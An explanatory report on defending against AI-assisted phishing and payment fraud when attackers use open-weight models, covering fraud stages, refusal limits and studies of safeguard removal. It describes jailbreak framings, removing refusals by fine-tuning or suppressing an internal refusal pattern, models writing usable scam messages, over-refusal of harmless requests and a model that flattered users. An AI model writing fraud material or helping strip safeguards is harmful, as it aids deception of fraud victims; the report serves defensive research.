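# Defences against AI-enabled social engineering when attackers use open-weight models

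## What is AI-enabled social engineering, and what changes with an open-weight model?

Social engineering is the practice of deceiving a person into giving away information, money or access. The deceiver usually poses as someone the target has reason to trust, such as a bank, an employer, a supplier or a relative. The target then types a password into a fake page, reads out a security code or approves a payment. In AI-enabled social engineering, a generative AI model does part of the deceiver's work. Most often it writes the messages, but it can also research the target, keep up a conversation over several days, or imitate a voice. Criminals used social engineering long before these models existed, and still commit it without them. Language models reduce the human time needed to write fluent text tailored to each victim.

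Companies that build language models train them to refuse to help with fraud. This training is one of several protections when a company keeps the model on its own servers (a closed model). If the company instead publishes the model for anyone to download, run and change (an open-weight model), the training is almost the only protection, and a criminal can remove it. Everyone else then has to find other places to stop the attack.

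### Forms of attack

Phishing is social engineering through messages that appear to come from a trusted sender. According to *Phishing* (2021), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the sender wants the recipient to reveal personal information or download malicious software. Spear phishing is tailored to one recipient using facts about that person, and the guide calls attacks on high-profile people whaling. Phishing by text message (smishing) tries to get the recipient to follow a link, download a file or begin a conversation. Voice phishing (vishing) uses phone calls or voice messages, sometimes with a cloned voice, which is synthetic speech that a program generates from recordings of a real person.

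CISA also advised readers to look out for generic greetings, misspellings and poor grammar, which was reasonable in 2021. Current language models write clean prose in many languages and can include the recipient's name, job and recent projects if someone supplies them, so a message without errors is no longer reassuring.

*SoK*, a survey of phishing written by language models (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), divides the typical message into four parts: a pretext (an invented situation or identity), a requested action, a persuasive cue such as a deadline, and something to act on, usually a link. A language model can write all four, but writing alone does not register a web domain, get a message past a mail filter or collect the passwords that victims type. The survey does not cover those operations. They matter for defence because most frauds need several of them, and each involves a company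 other than the model's developer.

In business email compromise, one of the costliest forms of social engineering, a criminal impersonates a supplier, an executive or another business contact, typically to redirect a payment. The emails often contain no link. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a public notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes the targets as businesses and individuals who make legitimate transfers of funds. The criminal frequently begins by taking over a real email account, through social engineering or by breaking into a computer. The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a US non-profit organisation, lists variants that the FBI recognises, including a supposed chief executive ordering the finance chief to wire money and a supposed supplier asking for payment to a different bank account. In one example on the FBI's page *Business email compromise*,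 a homebuyer receives a message, apparently from the company handling the sale, with instructions for wiring the down payment.

IC3 received 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) in 2025, with losses of $216 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of $3.05 billion. The average loss per complaint was roughly $1,100 for phishing and spoofing and $123,000 for business email compromise.

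Only 135 of the business email compromise complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $30 million, about one per cent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the recipient of a well-written email cannot reliably tell whether AI wrote it. Investment scam complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, and the FBI similarly believes that many victims of these scams do not realise how far AI was involved. The figures are consistent with that view, but also with most of the frauds having used no AI.

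### Weights, refusals and hosted safeguards

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that set how strongly each part of the model's calculation influences the next part. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match a very large body of text. The trained weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model without needing anything more from the company that trained it.

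After this first training, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore add safety fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on harmful requests paired with suitable answers, often together with human ratings that favour refusals. This changes the weights so that a refusal becomes the most likely output when a new request resembles the harmful examples. Safety fine-tuning does not normally delete the model's ability to write a persuasive letter. Both the refusals and that ability depend on the weights, so a user who can change the weights can weaken the refusals and keep the ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

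Hosted safeguards sit outside the model. A closed model runs on servers its developer controls, so every request and answer passes through them. The developer can screen this traffic with a classifier, a second program that blocks suspicious items. It can also check customers' identities, keep records and ban accounts. Records are especially useful against fraud because they can show a suspicious pattern across messages that look like ordinary office work individually, such as four hundred polite queries about overdue invoices sent in one afternoon to four hundred firms, each under a different name.

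A developer can also repair or withdraw a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because it cannot reach the copies people have downloaded. People download the model more than three million times a month from the model library Hugging Face. Developers can publish filters alongside open weights, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial for users to disable.

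Where the model runs matters as much as whether its weights are public. Some people use open-weight models through an online service, whose operator can filter requests and ban customers much as the developer of a closed model can. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai can guard its own hosted version, but those protections don't apply when someone runs the weights on other hardware. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, the model itself declined none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, declined so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Those results do not cover phishing, but they show how much refusal training varies between developers.

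The hardest case for defenders is a local model, meaning an open-weight model run on hardware the user controls, because no outsider sees the requests. A criminal probably loses little quality by using one. AISI put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, and writing a plausible business email is much easier for a model than attacking a network.

### A false change of bank details

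In an invented example, a furniture maker with sixty staff buys timber from the same supplier every month, and an accounts clerk pays the invoices. A criminal with a local model wants to divert the next payment, £48,000, to a different account.

The criminal first chooses a target. The furniture maker is suitable because it pays large, regular invoices and its website names the person who handles them. A model can quickly sort through a long list of such firms, and none of this touches the furniture maker's own systems.

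The attacker next finds out who the supplier is, who signs its emails and when payment falls due. Some of this is available from public sources. Breaking into the supplier's mailbox would reveal nearly all of it and provide genuine invoices to copy, and the model could then summarise months of correspondence in minutes. A break-in also leaves traces, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar place, which the company running the mailbox may notice.

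The model then writes the message. The pretext is that the supplier has changed banks, the requested action is an update to the clerk's payment records, and the persuasive cue is the approaching due date. The message contains an account number instead of a link. A closed model might refuse this request, or answer it and leave a record that could later lead to a ban. The local model no longer refuses requests, and only the attacker can read any record of its use.

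The criminal can send the message from a web domain that closely resembles the supplier's or from the supplier's hijacked mailbox. Either way, it has to pass through the furniture maker's mail provider. The provider may be able to detect the lookalike domain because it is new and the clerk has never received mail from it. A message from the hijacked mailbox, however, comes from the supplier's real address and may continue an existing thread.

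The clerk might write back to ask why the details have changed. Replying once took a fraudster time and risked clumsy phrasing, so a criminal running many frauds at once might have dropped the target. With a model, the fraudster can reply promptly in the supplier's usual tone, and could follow up with a phone call in a cloned voice. But the conversation also gives the clerk more time and material in which to notice something odd.

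The clerk changes the stored account number and pays the invoice. The clerk has the authority to pay and has signed in properly, and the furniture maker does owe the money. This is authorised payment fraud, in which the deceived victim makes the payment, so a bank that checks only whether the right customer gave the order will find nothing wrong. An out-of-band check, which here means ringing the supplier on a number already in the firm's files rather than one from the email, would probably have exposed the fraud.

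Cashing out means moving the money on before anyone freezes it. The FBI describes a case from March 2025 in which a homebuyer in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was also a victim of a different scam and had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI's recovery team had the account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the transfer and the sending bank recalled it.

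In 2025, the team took 3,900 incidents to banks, which froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted theft, or 58 per cent. That rate covers only cases that reached the team, and losses reported to IC3 that year totalled $20.9 billion, so it does not show what an average victim can expect to recover.

### Who can see or stop each stage

Five parties might notice or interrupt a fraud like the one against the furniture maker.

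| Stage | Developer of a closed model | Developer of an open-weight model, run locally | Mail provider | Employer | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Can see and refuse requests to the model | Nothing | Nothing | Can limit what it publishes about staff and suppliers | Nothing |
| Gathering facts | Can see and refuse research done through the model | Nothing | Can detect a break-in to a mailbox it runs | Can limit what it publishes and secure its own accounts | Nothing |
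| Writing | Can refuse, filter, record and ban | Nothing, once the user removes the refusals | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Delivery | Nothing, unless the model itself sends the mail | Nothing | Can block, quarantine or label the message | Can add its own filters and warnings | Nothing |
| Conversation | Can see replies drafted with the model | Nothing | Can scan each new message | Can give staff a quick way to report doubts | Nothing |
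| Victim's action | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Can require an out-of-band check and a second approver | Can compare the payee's name with the account, warn or delay |
| Cashing out | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Can report the loss at once | Can freeze, trace and recall the money |

When the attacker uses a local model, no defender remains at the writing stage. There is still at least one at every other stage, and these defenders can observe the same things regardless of which model, if any, wrote the email. The mail provider can see an unfamiliar sending domain, the employer can see a request to change a stored account number, and the bank can see a large first payment to a new payee. In voice phishing, the telephone company takes the mail provider's place.

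The developer of a closed model has limited power to prevent social engineering. It sees only the requests users send to its own model, and a criminal whose request is refused can reword it, switch to another model or write the email by hand. Once the message is sent, the developer usually cannot see the fraud that follows.

The other defenders can also fail. A mail provider may pass a message from a hijacked mailbox because its technical details are genuine. A clerk may call the number in the fraudulent email and reach the fraudster. A bank can freeze only the money still in the account when the fraud is reported.

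## Why do built-in refusals miss phishing requests even in unmodified models?

A criminal may not need to remove a model's refusals, because unmodified models often write phishing messages on request. Sometimes nothing in the request distinguishes the fraud from ordinary office work. At other times the request makes the fraud plain and the model writes the message anyway. Better training can reduce the second kind of failure, but it cannot give the model facts that the request leaves out.

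### The argument from missing context

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a phishing email lacks the facts it would need to recognise the request as harmful. The email might tell the recipient that a project deadline is close and ask them to follow a link or open an attachment. Honest emails do this all the time, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that "phishing emails are just regular emails". The harm lies in the web page behind the link or in the attached file, and the person requesting the email need not show the model either one. The model therefore has to decide whether to help based on text that would suit an honest sender equally well. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails,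 which would also block legitimate uses such as marketing.

The same reasoning applies to frauds that involve no link. A supplier that really had changed banks would send much the same message as the one the furniture maker received. Whether the message is fraudulent depends on who owns the account, which the model cannot check.

A better model would not help if honest users and fraudsters sent exactly the same request, because a model's chance of refusing depends only on what it receives and would be the same for both groups. With ten fraudsters among 10,000 users, a model that refused 90 per cent of these requests would stop nine frauds and turn away 8,991 honest people. Lowering the refusal rate to spare honest users would reduce the number of frauds stopped by the same proportion.

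Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish requests for ordinary emails from jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. Developers can potentially fix jailbreaks, but a request for an ordinary email breaks no rule, so they have nothing to fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so training a model to refuse it makes sense. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot verify consent. Many developers solve that problem by making their models refuse all nudity, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the tradeoff is worthwhile. Refusing all email would block phishing requests too, but it would be much harder to justify because hardly anyone would want such a model. Their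 case against refusals for phishing rests partly on this drawback.

### When the request reveals the purpose

The argument is strongest for a short, neutral message and weakens as the model gets more information. A user supplies the missing context by openly asking for a phishing email, or by naming a bank to impersonate and asking for a page that collects its customers' passwords.

Models tend to refuse more often when the wording of a request shows the harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares refusals across 14 categories of harm. Overall, the models refused about 95 per cent of requests concerning violent crimes but only 47 per cent of those for specialised advice, where the same answer can be useful or harmful depending on who acts on it. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), four leading models answered none of 36 hazardous chemistry requests, even when testers made each request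 ten times without a jailbreak. A phishing request can fall at either end of this range, depending on how the attacker chooses to word it.

A long conversation can also reveal its purpose. A fraudster who has the model draft every reply must paste in the victim's questions and doubts, and after ten messages the text may plainly show someone pressing a stranger for money. The fraudster can avoid this by opening a new conversation for each reply and leaving out the history, but that takes some effort, and the replies may contradict each other.

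A hosted service's records are even more revealing. Narayanan and Kapoor think searching them for malicious use is technically far easier than building safety into the model, partly because a reviewer can compare an account's requests with an attack that has already been discovered.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to the essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He grants that the essay makes several important points but rejects its general claim. He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the surrounding system or the setting in which people use it. He argues that choosing well takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach do not help.

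The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless, but that defences against misuse must "primarily" sit outside the model. For phishing, the remaining disagreement is about how many requests contain evidence of their purpose. O'Keefe's point holds for those requests, but their number can fall because a fraudster who is refused can leave the purpose out of the next attempt.

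Developers could also limit what a model is able to do, instead of training it to judge when to help. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) makes the general case for treating these as different aims, partly because judgements about what is appropriate depend heavily on context. A developer worried about biological weapons might leave certain specialist material out of the training data. Phishing has no equivalent material to leave out, because it relies on the ability to write ordinary business correspondence.

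A higher refusal rate also does not guarantee that a model is refusing the right requests. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, the small model Airavata-7B refused about 41 per cent of the harmless requests in one test set and still complied with about 12 per cent of the harmful ones.

### Recognising phishing and writing it anyway

When a request alone is enough to identify the fraud, missing context cannot explain a model's failure to refuse it. In *GuardPhish*, published in April 2026, Mishra, Varshney and Doddipatla tested open-weight models on such requests. Between July and December 2025, they used two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Grok, to write requests based on about 42 scenarios from documented fraud campaigns. The scenarios covered fake websites, emails, text messages and telephone scripts. After discarding 39 per cent of the output as duplicates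 or otherwise unusable, they had 70,015 requests, half phishing and half legitimate.

Five open-weight models then classified every request as phishing or legitimate. Their majority vote set the label, and five human experts decided the 2,889 cases in which the models reached no consensus. In a separate test, the researchers gave 800 phishing requests, 200 for each channel, to eight models running offline with no outside monitoring, and counted how often the models produced something a fraudster could use directly.

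| Model | Agreement with the labels | Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Usable website output | Usable email | Usable text message | Usable phone script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 26.0% | 2.5% | 4% | 33.5% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.8% | 5.4% | 35% | 45.5% | 48% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.1% | 5.8% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Phi-3 14B | 89.2% | 20.7% | 82% | 89% | 82% | 91.5% |
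| Mistral Small 24B | 96.2% | 6.4% | 68.5% | 85.5% | 44.5% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Not tested | Not tested | 13% | 26.5% | 37% | 36% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Not tested | Not tested | 53% | 59.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | Not tested | Not tested | 84% | 97.5% | 98% | 98.5% |

Mishra and colleagues call the difference between recognising and refusing an "enforcement gap". Their summary compares recognition of up to 96 per cent with harmful output of up to 98.5 per cent, but the figures come from different models. Gemma 2 and Mistral Small reached 96 per cent recognition, while the 98.5 per cent is from Vicuna, a 2023 model that was not included in the classification.

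Even within a single model, there is a large gap between detecting phishing requests and refusing them. As a classifier, Gemma 2 missed only about one per cent of the phishing requests, yet it wrote usable phone scripts for 75 per cent of those it received. Phi-3 classified so strictly that it flagged a fifth of the legitimate requests, yet it produced usable material for at least 82 per cent of the phishing requests in every channel. Llama 3.1 complied least, which the researchers attribute more to a general tendency to refuse than to training aimed at phishing. They also describe voice as consistently the easiest channel to exploit, although it ranked highest for only four of the eight models.

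Built-in refusals probably miss phishing requests because classifying a request and answering it are separate tasks, even though the same weights perform both. A model needs only general reading ability to recognise a description of fraud, but whether it refuses depends on whether its safety fine-tuning covered requests of that kind. A model asked for an email can write it without first classifying the request and acting on the result.

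The test probably widened the gap. For the classification task, the researchers gave each model a long definition of phishing and told it to count uncertain cases as phishing, which raises recognition. The labels came from the votes of the same five models, which may have inflated their scores further. If the models had received the same definition before the writing task, they might have refused more often.

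All eight models date from 2023 to 2025 and are small by current standards, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for newer open-weight models. However, criminals can keep using the old models as long as copies exist.

### A filter in front of the model

Mishra and colleagues propose classifying requests in a separate step, before they reach the language model. They trained five small classifiers on the GuardPhish data to block requests that look like phishing. The best correctly classified 98.27 per cent of the requests held back from training.

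The filter could perform worse in a real office. GPT-4o mini wrote the requests for phishing websites, emails and text messages, while Grok wrote the legitimate requests. The filter may have learned partly to tell one model's style from the other's, which would not help with requests written by people. Phishing also made up half of the test data, but would be very rare in a normal workplace. If the filter wrongly blocked 1.7 per cent of legitimate requests, a firm whose staff made 10,000 of them a month would have about 170 blocked, probably far more than the number of phishing requests.

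Separate filters may also duplicate the refusals they are meant to support. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) studied harmful requests in general and found that filters were better at catching requests that Gemma 4 and Qwen3 already refused than requests those models answered. A filter trained on phishing might do better, but its overall accuracy does not show how many of the requests it catches would otherwise have got through.

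Even so, such a filter could be worthwhile for an honest operator. A company that runs an open-weight model for its staff could use one to catch a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen login, and an online service could apply one to its customers. This works because the operator controls the path between the user and the model. An attacker running a local model is both user and operator, and can leave the filter out.

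### Tests on hosted models

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested six larger, unmodified models through their APIs: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The last two have open weights.

Each model received 40 requests for messages aimed at older people, making 240 tests in all. Ten requests asked openly for phishing, ten claimed that the user was a university researcher studying the problem, ten asked for a deceptive message without mentioning any crime, and ten falsely told the model that its safety filters were off. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers and counted a phishing message as compliance even if it came with a disclaimer.

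Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70 per cent of requests of at least one kind. In Lermen's own summary, *Jailbreaking AI models to phish elderly victims*, simple jailbreaks worked "pretty well" against Meta's and Google's systems, while ChatGPT and Claude "appeared a bit safer". In the other half of the study, about 11 per cent of 108 older volunteers clicked a link in a phishing email. While preparing those emails, the researchers told Meta AI outright that the goal was to scam people for money, and it wrote the email without a warning.

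With only ten requests of each kind, a single answer moves a model's score by ten percentage points, so the results can't support a fine ranking. Missing context is again a problem for the requests that mentioned no crime, since someone might want a grandchild's urgent plea for money for a short story or a fraud-awareness leaflet. The judging model was instructed to look for phishing, while the model under test was given only the request. If every such answer counts as a safety failure, a model could pass only by refusing honest users too. This does not excuse compliance with the requests that asked for phishing by name.

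The differences between developers support O'Keefe's view. All six models faced the same requests, so Claude and GPT-5 must have done better largely because of how their developers trained them or set up the services around them. But a fraudster can choose among models. Heiding and Lermen also point out that a safeguard that works 70 per cent of the time offers little protection, because a user can easily repeat a request or change it slightly.

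In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a newer study on a related subject, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people towards plainly harmful ends such as radicalisation. In August 2025, even the most cautious model they tested tried in about a quarter of cases. By February 2026, the newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, with no jailbreak. Developers can evidently train a model to refuse when the topic itself signals harm. This is much weaker evidence that they can train it to refuse to write a polite email about an invoice, which has no extreme topic for the model to recognise.

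### What refusals still achieve

A well-defended chatbot will probably refuse a blunt request for a scam message, and some casual users will then give up. Neither GuardPhish nor the study of older people measured how many do, because researchers sent the requests, not would-be fraudsters. Refusals do little against anyone more determined. "You can always bypass these things," Heiding says of chatbot defences in Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, a September 2025 report on the study of older people.

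On a hosted service, refusals can also help the operator detect misuse. One refused request is weak evidence, because researchers, novelists and security trainers all ask about fraud. But if a user rewords a refused request five times until the model answers, the operator has good reason to review the account's records. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some users.

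It is harder to tell how well this monitoring works in practice. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published too little about it for outsiders to judge. Heiding and Lermen note that by late 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models, and Anthropic had described similar work. Those reports cover only the networks the companies found, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the fraud went undetected.

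When a local model refuses, no operator learns of it, and the user can keep rewording the request without risk of losing an account.

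## Can safeguards in an open-weight model survive someone who wants to remove them?

A fraudster whose local model refuses a request can modify the model until it stops refusing, instead of rewording the request. This is known as safeguard removal, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. Many small models in the GuardPhish test wrote phishing messages without modification, so removal matters mainly for models trained to refuse more firmly. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers try to make removal more difficult. They have had some success with dangerous scientific knowledge, but phishing is a much harder case.

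### Why refusals are easy to remove

Safety fine-tuning leaves in place the abilities that a model gained in pretraining, the first stage of its training. Jain and colleagues (2023) call the effect of fine-tuning a "wrapper" on top of the model's underlying abilities, a description quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety fine-tuning in the same terms.

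Removing refusals takes far less training than teaching a new skill because it only reverses a tendency. One way to do it is to fine-tune the model further on examples in which it complies. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that ten examples were enough in a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues.

The other route alters the model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers it calculates between receiving a request and producing an answer. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Arditi and colleagues that traced refusal to a single pattern in this activity. Suppressing that pattern stops most refusals and disturbs little else. A model altered by either route can still write a business letter about as well as the original.

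Refusals can also weaken by accident. When Hossain and colleagues trained models further on harmless data, the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. A firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own customer-service records could therefore make it less cautious.

Removing a model's safeguards used to require an expert. The Financial Times reported that in May 2026 it used publicly available software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware (republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026).

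Many users can skip even that step, because Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models that other people have already altered by one such method, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. NPR also describes a cybercrime forum post, found by the AI security company Alice, whose writer wanted to get past a model's refusals so they could make scam calls. Another user recommended a tool for removing safeguards. The post shows that some fraudsters are interested in altered models, but not how many use them or whether they make more money by doing so.

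### TamperBench

Developers of safeguards usually test their own methods, and each uses different attacks and measures of success. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test many models in the same way. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Six kinds fine-tune the model on harmful material, two fine-tune it on harmless material to imitate accidental damage, and one alters its internal activity while it runs.

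For each pairing of model and method, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. It rejected any combination that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 per cent of its original value. Without this cap, the program could have chosen a model that agreed to every request but could no longer give useful answers. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent.

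The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a marking scheme. A second AI model judges whether each answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. A refusal scores 0, while a specific and convincing answer scores close to 1. The tested model's overall score is the average of these scores, not the share of requests it answered, so a model that scores 0.74 could have answered nearly all of them, some poorly.

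All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the method that worked best against each one. Among models of seven or eight billion parameters with no added hardening, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective method averaged 0.84 across the models, and the other five that used harmful data averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. Blocking the best method would therefore gain a developer little, because an attacker could switch to another.

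Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other research groups had hardened, each with a different method. Representation Routing and CRL disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers. ReFAT and LAT train the model to refuse even while its internal activity is being disrupted. TAR trains the model against simulated rounds of malicious fine-tuning.

None of the five safeguards withstood tampering. CRL reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 against 0.35 for the ordinary model, but made no difference to the average under malicious tampering. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it made the model less capable even before any tampering, with a score of about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the TAR model still scored only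 24 per cent under more lenient marking.

TAR may protect better than the main figures suggest. When the researchers used a different AI judge, the TAR model's average score after malicious tampering was 0.41, well below the ordinary model's 0.76. But the TAR model had lost so much ability that few people would choose to use it.

The test is limited because most of the models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues also tested two larger models, using only one or two methods, and reached 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B. Size alone therefore gave no protection up to 70 billion parameters.

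Some of the 21 models also had few safeguards to begin with. Several were base models, which have not had the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any tampering. A high score for such a model reflects its original state more than the strength of the attack.

TamperBench measured compliance with harmful requests in general and did not test phishing separately. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) lists sophisticated email scams among the possible consequences. The benchmark's result probably applies to phishing, since nothing suggests that refusals of phishing requests are harder to remove than refusals of requests about weapons.

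### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's refusals survive attempts to remove them. In a typical version, the developer simulates malicious fine-tuning, looks at how the model's behaviour changes, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer repeats this many times before releasing the model.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen such defences and found two basic strategies. Most are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The rest let it learn but are designed to make its general ability collapse as it does, so that the attacker's model agrees to write a scam email but produces nonsense.

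Both strategies have the same weakness. The developer has to commit to a defence before release, whereas the attacker sees the finished weights and then decides how long to train. A defence built to withstand a short attack may do nothing against a longer one. A developer can simulate longer attacks, but the attacker can always train for longer than the simulation did.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and continued the same attack well beyond the usual stopping point, at three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with an average rise of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. At the highest speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

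One combination, the defence VAA on the model Zephyr, did hold, with harmfulness staying below 0.07 throughout. But the protected model started with much less general ability than the ordinary one (0.43 against 0.66). In some other runs, harmfulness rose while ability fell, so the attacker gained a more obedient but less useful model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, used a single set of harmful examples, and can't say whether VAA would have survived a longer attack.

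Methods for protecting safeguards are improving. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* presents PATCHER, which reuses each simulated attack over many rounds of training. This lets it simulate longer attacks than was computationally practical for earlier defences. The paper reports that, compared with the next-best method, PATCHER cut successful attacks by 67.5, 53.4 and 54.8 per cent on three sets of harmful requests.

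Those figures all come from attacks that used one collection of harmful examples. On the first set of requests, the attacked model gave harmful answers 18 per cent of the time with PATCHER and 56 per cent with ordinary safety training. When the attack used a different collection, the rates were 71 and 76 per cent. An attacker can choose the collection, so the smaller improvement better indicates how much protection a developer could count on.

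This fits a pattern that Casper and colleagues describe. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of malicious fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers test these methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

These defences rely on a difference between harmful training examples, which the model should resist learning from, and harmless ones. That difference is small in phishing, because a fraudulent business email reads much like a genuine one. A model that resisted learning from fraudulent emails would probably also resist learning from genuine ones, making it hard for firms to adapt the model to their own correspondence. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

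### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

With filtering, the developer removes material on a dangerous subject from the data before pretraining, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, not just switch off a refusal.

O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model's pretraining data. Their filter first searched every document for terms on a list. The stricter version removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the data. A more selective version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than one per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

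They then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full collection and some on filtered versions. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than random guessing on one form of the biology test. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

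Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is still cheap to undo in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable training data. In their own experiments, they filtered virus data out of the training data for models that analyse proteins, then restored the largest model's lost performance for about $80.

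The data may be the harder part to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology texts and test questions they used belong to a set that cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. They do not know how much of it an attacker would need. Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. When given a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered questions about biological threats nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

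Finer filtering can strengthen the effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

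Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering training data can build lasting safeguards when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets narrower scientific topics or simple propensities such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. They also cite a test in which filtering had little effect on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works better on scientific knowledge than on propensities because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people or go along with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge. Similarly, Rathi and Radford point out that even if a filter removes every toxic passage, the same words will still appear in harmless contexts in the training data.

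### Why phishing is a hard case for filtering

None of these studies tried to filter out the ability to write phishing messages. Rathi and Radford come closest, saying that developers want models that write good prose but do not help to run disinformation campaigns, but their experiments cover only medicine. Any conclusion about phishing is therefore an inference, though the evidence points fairly clearly to one answer.

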